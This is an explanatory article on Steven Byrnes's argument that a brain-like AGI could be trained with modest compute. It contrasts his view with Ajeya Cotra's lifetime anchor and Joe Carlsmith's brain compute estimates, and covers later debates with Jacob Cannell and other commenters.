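# Steven Byrnes on brain-like AGI, the lifetime anchor and modest training compute

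## The lifetime anchor in Cotra's 2020 forecast

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work out unfamiliar problems and run large projects without human help. It would use learning and inference algorithms similar in principle to the human brain's, without copying the brain's neurons. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that if somebody discovered those algorithms and ran them on computer chips, training such a system from scratch could plausibly cost less than $10 million, and transformative AI could plausibly be less than ten years away at that point. By "plausibly" he meant a probability above 25% or so. Byrnes assumed that the brain's algorithm differs fundamentally from today's neural networks and that people will eventually work it out, though he did not quite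 believe these assumptions.

Byrnes contrasted his view with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined this more exactly as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The lifetime anchor, one of the report's six ways of estimating the cost, starts from the computation that one human brain performs while growing up. It gives by far the lowest figure of the six, and Cotra thought it unlikely to be right.

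### From a quantity of computation to a date

Forecasters had compared computers with brains long before 2020. Cotra told Filan that forecasters in the tradition of Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky estimate how powerful the brain is as a computer, then predict when an equally powerful machine will cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their forecasts tended to land between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought that was too early, because someone who owns a computer that could run a brain-like program still has to find the program. In machine learning, this is done by training, which requires running the model an enormous number of times.

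Cotra's central quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP; FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Because the numbers are so large, people in this debate write them in the form 1e24, meaning 10 to the power 24, and count differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The forecast has two halves. In the first, Cotra builds a probability distribution over the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. In the second, she asks for each later year how likely it is that the requirement has fallen within somebody's means:

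FLOP required that year ≤ (dollars available for one training run) × (FLOP per dollar)

In Cotra's forecast, three trends make the required training computation more affordable over time. According to a summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and after 2025 the largest training budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Cotra set the 2025 budget at $1 billion and the 2025 price at about 4e17 FLOP per dollar, so that budget would buy about 4e26 FLOP. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed slower algorithmic progress, with the requirement halving every three and a half years and falling at most a hundredfold in total.

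Affordability is only a proxy for arrival. Data or training environments could hold things up after the computation becomes cheap, and a collection of specialised systems could transform the economy before any single model does. With those caveats the report gives, in the summary by Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a chance of over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. (Those dates now look late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, according to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).)

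Most of the uncertainty is in the first half. Cotra told Filan that the distribution over required computation spans about 22 orders of magnitude. It is a weighted mixture of six hypotheses, each starting from a different biological quantity, plus an allowance for the chance that all six are too low. The medians and weights below come from Cotra's report.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
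|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 1e27 (1e28 after an adjustment) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | The same running cost, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
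| Neural network, long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Anyone who checks these against secondary accounts will find discrepancies. Epoch AI, for instance, has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round.

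### How much the brain computes

Every hypothesis in the table except the evolution anchor depends on one number, the computing power of a human brain. Cotra took it from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which involves working out how much arithmetic it takes to model the signals between brain cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

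Neurons signal by firing electrical spikes, which travel to other neurons across junctions called synapses. The basic event to count is therefore one spike arriving at one synapse. Carlsmith sets out the arithmetic in a shorter companion post, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*:

- The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and a neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second.
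- A simple model of what one such spike does to the receiving neuron costs about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the simple model leaves something out.
- Multiplying gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. With 1e11 neurons, the total again comes to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. The central value of 1e15 FLOP/s corresponds to 1e15 synapses, each passing one spike per second at 1 FLOP per spike. Cotra told Filan that computation inside neurons need not overturn this estimate, because synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more. The computation inside a neuron would have to be over a thousand times that of a synaptic event before it dominated the total.

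This estimate is uncertain, and Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, says plainly that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. He names learning, the slow change of synapses with experience, as a significant source of uncertainty, and he sets aside chemical and other signalling mainly because it is slower, less precise or rarer than spiking. He puts less trust in a second method, which scales up from artificial systems that imitate the retina and gives anything from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, depending on the system used. Some neural-network models of single neurons need so much compute that they could imply 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's task performance, and that it is less than 10% likely that more than 1e21 is needed.

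Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would probably be enough for human-level performance, given the right software. He declines to call his figure the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s or the minimum needed. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn whether you have enough for a new one. If the old bridge used 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 will do, but a better design might need far fewer.

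This was not a large amount of compute by 2020 standards. A V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would supply the required arithmetic, though not necessarily the memory or bandwidth. Finding suitable software is harder than getting the hardware.

### Two ways of pricing the training

The three neural-network hypotheses together carry 65% of the weight, and they show what the lifetime anchor leaves out. Cotra first raises the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s tenfold for these hypotheses. She subtracts about one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, then adds about two because human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones, as with cameras and eyes. The resulting model uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time in which it takes in as much as a person would in one second, however fast the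 hardware runs. If it resembles existing networks, it has around 3e14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Cotra then extrapolates how much data such a model needs:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of data points, with α around 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and a year or more for learning a new profession.

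Under this rule, a model with 3e14 parameters needs roughly 1e13 data points. At the short-horizon median of 32 subjective seconds per data point and 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 3e30 FLOP, close to the 1e31 that Cotra got from the full distributions. Lengthening the horizon from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the training compute by about a million, which accounts for most of the gap between 1e31 and 1e38. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

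The lifetime anchor has none of this machinery. There is no model size in it, no data requirement and no horizon. Cotra goes straight to a total, on the premise that our learning algorithms will be about as efficient as a child's, give or take a constant factor:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

A billion seconds, just under 32 years, is Cotra's rough figure for the time from infancy to peak productivity; Byrnes rounds it to 30 years. Cotra estimates the cost of the total from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, whose training took about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. At that rate, a dollar buys 1e17 FLOP and a human lifetime of computation costs $10 million, which is the source of the figure in Byrnes's answer.

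Cotra multiplied the estimate of 1e24 FLOP for one lifetime's computation by an inefficiency factor with a median of 1,000, chiefly because existing networks need far more data than a person does and because human artefacts tend to take more resources to make than their natural counterparts. That gives 1e27 FLOP, which would cost $10 billion at the AlphaStar price. An earlier version of the model used a factor of about 1, which Cotra raised because she found that version of the anchor much less likely. She in effect calls the choice of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and the distribution around it has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a long tail towards higher compute requirements.

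The lifetime anchor is still far from the other hypotheses. Spending 1e27 FLOP to train the model described above, at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, would give it 1e11 subjective seconds of experience, or a little over 3,000 years. Extrapolating from existing networks gives a requirement a hundred times larger, even if every data point lasted only one second. If the lifetime anchor is right, either the model can be much smaller than Cotra assumed or it learns from far less data than current networks do.

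### Removing the cheapest outcomes

A distribution that wide, centred on 1e27, puts a good deal of probability on training runs that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought this could not be right, since some company would presumably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with massive economic impact. She therefore adjusted all six distributions, setting the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP to zero and leaving probabilities above 1e27 alone. Between the two, she reduced the penalty evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a requirement of 1e25, the halfway point, keeps about half its original probability and the unadjusted lifetime figure of 1e24 keeps about a quarter.

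The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, compared with about 10% for the short-horizon network and under 5% for the other anchors. It raised the lifetime anchor's median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, which would cost $100 billion at the AlphaStar price. The median used in the forecast is therefore four orders of magnitude above the bare calculation, with three coming from the inefficiency factor and one from the cut.

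Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one hides the loss, so Cotra accounted for it again when she set the weights by judgement. She describes the cut as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, although losing 30% is closer to a factor of 1.4. Undoing it would raise the anchor's weight from 5% to between 7% and 10%, depending on which factor is used. Most of her doubt about the anchor came instead from how much data the neural networks of 2020 needed to learn anything.

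## Byrnes's case that a brain-like algorithm would be cheap to train

Byrnes and Cotra both start from 1e24 FLOP for one human lifetime. Cotra multiplies it by a thousand, while Byrnes expects to need less than the original figure, because he makes different assumptions about what somebody will be training. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* lists four:

- Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which is a learning algorithm together with an inference algorithm, the procedure that puts learned knowledge to use.
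- This algorithm differs fundamentally from deep neural networks. A new network architecture would not count as different enough.
- People are able to understand the algorithm, but nobody yet knows how it works.
- People will eventually figure it out and get TAI from it. Byrnes later added that he also assumes no unrelated line of research gets there first.

Byrnes presents no evidence for any of these assumptions in the post. He compares them to the views of Jeff Hawkins, who writes about the brain and thinks that the cortex, its folded outer layer, runs largely one common algorithm. Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected the assumptions, so Byrnes wonders whether his position even counts as a disagreement with her.

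The assumption that people can understand the algorithm affects the estimate of training compute as well as the date. When a commenter asked about it, Byrnes said the alternative was a learning algorithm as convoluted as a Rube Goldberg machine, which people could find only by automated search through a huge space of candidates. The search itself would take compute, and it might well find an algorithm unlike the brain's, in which case the brain would be a poor guide to how much compute that algorithm needs.

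### Objections from existing networks

Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it fits badly with how neural networks scale. She saw two ways it could still be true. First, a transformative model might need only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of the brain's figure or less, and learn from tasks that give feedback within ten seconds. This would mean that human-designed architectures are far more efficient than the ones natural selection found. Second, a brain-sized model might learn from vastly less data than the trends suggest. Researchers would have to achieve this within two to five years, and she knew of no plausible way to do it.

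Byrnes replies that these trends describe deep neural networks, and he sees no reason why a fundamentally different algorithm would follow them. He is right given his assumptions, but he is in effect assuming that someone finds the route to better data efficiency that Cotra could not see.

Cotra also thought that if so little compute were enough to train transformative AI (TAI), a company should have done it already, so she cut the lowest-compute outcomes from her distribution. Byrnes answers that people can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. The absence of TAI in 2020 therefore implies that nobody knew a method that needed so little compute, but such a method could still be found.

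Cotra's broader worry is that the lifetime anchor implies a sudden jump in world economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%, without passing through the rates in between. Most technologies improve fairly continuously. Byrnes accepts the jump and expects a massive "hardware overhang", meaning that far more computing power would already exist than the new algorithm needs. Anyone who thinks such jumps are rare has a reason to doubt his assumptions, though not his reasoning from them.

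Some of the gap between the two exists because Cotra's numbers are for the algorithms of 2020. But even the full hundredfold improvement she allows the lifetime anchor lowers its median only to 1e26 FLOP. Byrnes needs an improvement at least a hundred times larger, and it has to come from one discovery.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Cotra gave four reasons for her inefficiency factor, the most concrete being the amount of data used to train existing models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 100 lifetimes of experience at human reading speed. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on about 200 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar on 10,000, and none of the three was close to transformative. Byrnes replies that a brain-like algorithm would presumably need about as little data as a brain does. That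 is reasonable if people copy everything that makes the brain efficient, but less so if they copy only part of it.

Cotra's next reason is that a network's size affects training compute in two ways. A network that does ten times as much computation per second also has more parameters and therefore needs more data, so training it takes about a hundred times as much compute. Byrnes doesn't discuss this reason, but his reply about scaling trends applies to it too.

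He also doesn't address her suggestion that evolution gives babies a head start, such as a rough idea of what faces look like, how language is structured or how objects behave. Researchers might need trial and error to build the same head start into a machine, or the machine might need extra training to catch up. Byrnes says answering some of Cotra's reasons would require a detailed discussion of neuroscience, which he leaves for later.

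The remaining reason is a brief comparison that Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, made between human artefacts and their natural counterparts. He found that the artefacts tend to be one to three orders of magnitude worse in the energy they use, and three to five orders worse in the energy needed to make them. Cotra thought the brain's FLOP/s resembled the energy a thing uses and a lifetime's FLOP resembled the energy needed to make it, so she expected a larger penalty for training than for running the finished model.

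Byrnes points out that if the machine learns as efficiently as a person, the penalty on its total training compute must equal the penalty on its compute per second, because both learners would need the same number of seconds of experience. He then argues that the right penalty is zero, because Cotra has already accounted for it.

### 200 kilowatts or 200 megawatts

He illustrates this with electricity. If a computer performs 5e9 FLOP per joule, matching Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, against about 20 watts for a real brain. The computer is therefore 10,000 times less efficient. (A commenter objected that graphics chips do about a thousand times better than this, and Byrnes agreed that they were the fairer comparison. The logic is the same with either number.)

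It would clearly be a mistake to raise the estimate to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human artefacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than natural ones, since the 200 kilowatts already include all the inefficiency of our chips. Byrnes thinks Cotra makes the same mistake with training. Carlsmith had already translated neurons and synapses into computer arithmetic, and Cotra priced that arithmetic at what real machine-learning projects pay. Adding another factor of 1,000 for human inefficiency would count that inefficiency twice.

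The reply is a good argument against a penalty for inefficient hardware, but Cotra wrote that her adjustment was for how sophisticated "our architectures and algorithms" seemed to be in 2020. If a learning algorithm needed 1,000 lifetimes of experience to learn what a child learns in one, training it would take 1e27 FLOP even on a chip that matched the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't account for inefficient algorithms, because he asked how much computing power would be enough given the right software.

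So the double-counting argument does not reduce the worry about poor learning algorithms. Byrnes avoids that worry only by assuming that people have found the brain's algorithm. He has some room for error, because a flawed copy that needed ten lifetimes of experience would cost about $100 million at Cotra's 2020 price. That is more than his $10 million figure, but a large company could easily afford it.

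### Why the factor might be below 1

Byrnes goes further and guesses that the inefficiency factor is well below 1, at least once people have spent a few years on efficient implementations. He treats simulating the brain's neurons on a chip as a factor of 1 by definition. Understanding the algorithm those neurons run and programming it directly should take much less compute.

A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds. It could also simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and have the simulated calculator do the multiplication, but that would be dramatically slower. Byrnes's biological example is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons sending a wave of activity round and round in a loop. A programmer who knew that this was all the circuit did could replace the 30 neurons and their connections with one line of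 code:

y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is time, ω is the speed of the rhythm and φ is its starting point. Chips also have options that brains lack, because they are perhaps ten million times faster than neurons. A fast processor that does few things at once can imitate a slow one that does many, but not the other way round.

This is a good reason to expect some saving in compute, though Byrnes doesn't estimate how much, and the calculator comparison probably exaggerates it. Carlsmith allows only 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, so his estimate leaves out most of the biology, whereas a transistor-level simulation leaves out very little of the circuit. Once a program uses only about 1 FLOP per spike, it can save much more only by leaving out most of the synaptic events. That is easy for a circuit that computes a sine wave, but it may be much harder for the parts of the brain that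 store what a person knows, because the detail in the connections could be the knowledge itself.

Byrnes can reach his headline figure without a large saving. A factor of exactly 1 gives a cost of $10 million at Cotra's price, and any lower factor costs less.

### Defending only the conditional

One commenter on the post agreed that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but called the assumptions the "load-bearing" part. The commenter could imagine biological evidence that intelligence depends on a learning algorithm unlike deep networks, but asked why we should think that people can understand it, or that they will find it before another approach succeeds, given how much effort is already going into other approaches.

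Byrnes replied that he was arguing only "IF assumptions THEN conclusion", and that he had given no reason in the post to be highly confident in the assumptions. He also said that the time to AGI by any one path is an upper limit on the time to AGI overall, since other paths can only make it arrive sooner.

This is a fair defence, but it limits how a forecaster can use the result. Byrnes has not shown that Cotra's 5% weight was too low, because that would require a probability that his assumptions are true. His conditional claim is also easier to establish than it looks in one respect, because assuming a brain's data efficiency already removes most of Cotra's factor. Byrnes then argues that hardware deserves no further penalty and that direct implementation should save some compute.

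### Does the brain learn from scratch?

In a later series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes argued for part of what he had assumed, chiefly in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022). A system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within one lifetime. Examples are a neural network with random starting weights and, trivially, a blank flash drive. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back. The brainstem and hypothalamus do not, and they keep a newborn alive while the other regions learn.

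Byrnes thinks the genome specifies the brain's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, so he does not consider it a blank slate.

This affects the estimate of training compute, because a lifetime's computation would leave out much of the learning that produces an intelligent adult if evolution had in effect pretrained the cortex. If the cortex starts from nothing, the lifetime figure covers all of that learning. Starting from nothing would also mean that people need so little data because of how they learn, not because they were born knowing things. That supports the idea that the brain's algorithm is better than those of 2020, but it doesn't show that the two are fundamentally different, since deep networks learn from scratch too.

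Byrnes's evidence varies in quality. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But he is wary of evidence from newborns. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights. By three months, a baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

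He puts more weight on the uniformity of the cortex. Its regions handle vision, language, planning and movement, yet he thinks they all run more or less the same algorithm. The three-layered parts, for example, change gradually into the six-layered parts, which he would not expect if the two ran unrelated algorithms. He can't see how regions running the same algorithm could do such different jobs unless they learned them.

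Byrnes also argues from the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which make up more than half of the brain's neurons. These cells mix incoming signals in many combinations, and Byrnes thinks their fine wiring is random, partly because a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify it. Cells further along would then have to learn what the mixed signals mean. This argument has limited relevance to AGI, because Byrnes thinks AGI could work without a cerebellum. Some people without one live independently and hold jobs.

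Byrnes is persuaded most by his own experience, which other people can't easily check. He has spent years using this hypothesis to explain facts about the brain and behaviour, and he keeps finding explanations he likes.

He also uses learning from scratch to defend the assumption that people can understand the algorithm. In deep learning, the training procedure is short and simple, while the trained network is very complicated. Neuroscientists would only have to work out the brain's equivalent of the training procedure. Byrnes adds that people invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with our ancestors' lives. He can imagine a learner built on general principles inventing it, but not a collection of special-purpose tricks.

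### What evolution might have supplied

Many researchers think the brain is much closer to a collection of separate innate algorithms for language, physics, biology, social relations and so on. Byrnes calls this view "evolved modularity" in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), and its advocates include the psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus. If they are right, there is no single core algorithm to discover, and the computation in one lifetime leaves out much of what evolution did. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that babies are born with so much, but in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* he told AI Impacts that he would expect AGI later if he learned that they were.

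A commenter on Byrnes's 2022 post asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start if it could. Animals have had to see edges for as long as they have had eyes, so it would make sense for them to be born with an edge detector. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers have sewn shut. The commenter doubted that any animal has time to learn everything from scratch, and pointed out that engineers invented convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in images, because more generic networks learned too slowly.

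Byrnes replied that convolutional networks start from random weights, so they learn from scratch as well. A learner can find some patterns more easily than others without already knowing any of them. The sewn-eyelid evidence doesn't rule out learning from scratch, because his definition allows for learning before birth, possibly from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina. The commenter eventually granted that a program could start from scratch and end up working much like the brain, perhaps after somewhat longer training. Even if a machine needed an extra year or two of experience to learn about edges and objects, training it would cost less than 10% more.

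The brain's system of rewards may be harder to replace. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, largely sympathetic to Byrnes, describes how the brainstem and hypothalamus train the rest of the brain with many different innate signals, which make young animals play, explore or attend to faces long before these habits are useful. The essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits Byrnes's division of the brain, although the essay calls his theory "far from validated in its details". The finding also suggests that much of what evolved in the brain is in the parts that train the rest. Developers who had the learning algorithm but not a good set of rewards might have to find one by trial and error, and each attempt that they could judge only in a fully trained system would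 require another lifetime of computation.

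## How much computation the training would take

In 2021 Byrnes argued only that training would need no more than 1e24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for one human lifetime. He has since estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level AGI, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), and to train one, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). His training estimate works out at about 2e22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the lifetime figure.

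### Running AGI on a gaming computer

The 2023 estimate is for an AGI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, three years after it becomes widely known how to build one. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run it at human speed. Such a computer has an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s. He gave an 85% chance that a single gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

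He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses and revises it downwards:

- **Synapses.** Byrnes uses 1e14, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. He traces the top of the range, 1e15, partly to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and partly to a calculation that treated every neuron as if it had as many synapses as a large cortical cell.
- **Firing rate.** He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. That leaves 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second.
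- **Cost per spike.** He allows 1 FLOP, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. He cites a model in which the branches of a cortical neuron mostly combine their inputs with logical ANDs and ORs, which would take much less than 1 FLOP per spike.

This gives 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Byrnes would then divide by perhaps 100 because programming the algorithm directly saves computation, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. Because of this margin, he calls 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

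In 2025 he added an example from video games. A perfect Super Nintendo emulator could barely run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, but in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz computers with less faithful emulators, which cut the computation by a factor of about 100. This example has the same weakness as his pocket calculator example, because 1 FLOP per spike already leaves out most of the biology.

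Other people's estimates vary widely. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3e17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his upper bound, although their question set a much lower bar for AGI than matching von Neumann. The researcher known as davidad replied to Byrnes that each synapse needs the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP/s, which would put the brain at 1e17 FLOP/s. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though Byrnes knows of no written argument for that.

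### How much a brain stores

The graphics card also has to store the AGI's knowledge and read it fast enough. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes thinks they store at most 10 GB of information. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 GB and would still hold 100 times as much as any human knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up about 1 GB. He thinks it occupies at least 10% of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB or less. As a check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all of that information 100 times a second.

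A commenter brought up Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone would take up several gigabytes. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB but didn't change his probabilities, saying that he had already allowed plenty of room for error. The change matters more than he suggests, because the card has only 24 GB of memory and most of the knowledge would have to stay in slower memory until it was needed.

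Byrnes does think human memory works roughly like this. You might see nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from eighth grade, and then the resemblance is obvious. That wouldn't happen if your brain searched everything it knew several times a second.

Byrnes made another correction in 2024, which affects training an AGI more than running it. A learner may need far more memory than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to track many unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one builds up. Developers can discard these hypotheses after training, which may be why they get better results from training a large model and compressing it than from training a small one. Byrnes guesses that tracking them accounts for less than 1% of the brain's spikes. Even if he is right, the memory a trained AGI needs is a poor guide to how much it needs while learning.

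### From running to training

In 2023, Byrnes wrote only a short section on training. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's brain then performs in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky had put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million", which Byrnes thinks he extrapolated from large language models. Byrnes attributes the gap of about seven orders of magnitude mainly to differences between the algorithms.

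The researcher Carl Shulman offers a more specific explanation. According to the scaling laws for neural networks, a learner as large as the brain should ideally train for millions of years, far longer than our ancestors lived. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation, partly because he thinks the brain's memory capacity is too small and partly because he sees no reason for the cortex to follow the same scaling laws.

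By 2025 he was saying one consumer gaming card would be roughly enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch as well as to run it. He also said training would take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend these numbers and refers readers to the 2023 post. Outside estimates put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2e25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2e22.

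The figure is consistent with his estimate for running an AGI. Twenty years is 6.3e8 seconds, so

6.3e8 seconds × 1e14 FLOP/s = 6.3e22 FLOP

A total of 2e22 FLOP allows about 3e13 FLOP for each second of experience, which is within Byrnes's range of 1e13 to 1e14. He doesn't need the unexplained factor of 100 to reach that total. At the AlphaStar price that Cotra used, such a run would cost $200,000, so the $10 million in Byrnes's 2021 post would cover 49 failed runs and a successful one.

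The single gaming card is less realistic. If the hardware runs at full speed throughout, training takes this long:

| Training compute | One RTX 4090 | Ten chips at 1e15 FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 2e22 FLOP | 7.6 years | 23 days |
| 6.3e22 FLOP | 24 years | 73 days |

A card just fast enough to run a mind at human speed would need 20 years to give it 20 years of experience, so in practice a developer would use more than one. To fit 20 years of experience into 23 days, the AGI would have to learn about 300 times faster than a person, or many copies would have to learn in parallel and combine what they had learned. Experience can come that fast from text and simulations, but not from a robot in the real world.

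### Compared with the training runs of 2026

Companies already use thousands of times more compute than this. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who credits rapid algorithmic progress. The figure includes the reinforcement learning and other training that follow the initial text prediction, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply there, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 1e26 FLOP.

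A training run of 1e26 FLOP is 100 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime and 5,000 times what Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need. If his estimate is right, the hardware overhang he expected already exists.

Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm to reduce training compute several thousandfold. Kaplan's disclosure is only weak evidence that such an algorithm exists. It shows that better methods can make language models much more capable without correspondingly larger training runs, but we can't tell from trends within language models whether a different kind of algorithm would need that much less compute.

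### Whether graphics cards suit a brain's arithmetic

Jacob Cannell, who has also written about brain-like AGI, agrees with Byrnes that the brain handles about 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, but disagrees about what it takes to reproduce them on a graphics card. In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post, he argued that a card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons in the brain have no synapse between them, so a full table of its connections would be mostly zeros. The table would have at least 1e15 entries, and the card would have to work through all of them 100 times a second. That comes to 1e17 FLOP/s, about 1,000 times what the RTX 4090 can do.

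Cannell also thinks memory would be a bottleneck. Running a single mind requires fetching about one byte from memory for every FLOP, or 1e14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch only 1e12, so one mind would need about 100 cards. Byrnes reports that Cannell estimates training would take about 1,000 cards, again because of memory.

Byrnes answers that the brain doesn't store anything like 1e14 bytes, so a good program wouldn't have to fetch that much. Cannell replies that compressed information takes more work to use. Some neural networks, for instance, store a three-dimensional scene very compactly but have to use all their parameters to work out a single point, while a large lookup table takes up far more space and finds the point almost immediately. If the brain is more like the lookup table, Byrnes can't assume both a small memory and little computation.

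Byrnes tested this idea on GPT-3. If compact storage takes so much computation, GPT-3 should need far more computation per thought than the parts of the brain that do similar work. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3e11 FLOP. A tenth of the cortex thinking for 0.3 seconds would use 3e12 FLOP, ten times as much.

Cannell put the GPT-3 figure closer to 8e11 and thought the brain's might be as low as 3e11, so he called it roughly a tie. He is probably right about GPT-3, since a forward pass alone takes about 2 FLOP for each of its 175 billion parameters. Even a tie would weaken the claim that the brain saves a great deal of computation by using so many synapses. But the comparison equates one pass through GPT-3 with 0.3 seconds of human thought, and neither Byrnes nor Cannell has much evidence for that.

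Cannell estimates that the language areas of the brain use 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP over a lifetime, compared with 3e23 for training GPT-3, so he isn't claiming that the total amount of arithmetic is large. If he is right, training needs about a thousand GPUs, which is too many for a gaming computer but not for a well-funded start-up.

Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, came to a similar conclusion. He assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses and got 68 terabytes, which would take about 960 data-centre chips and cost perhaps $50 million in all. He said AI companies could easily afford that.

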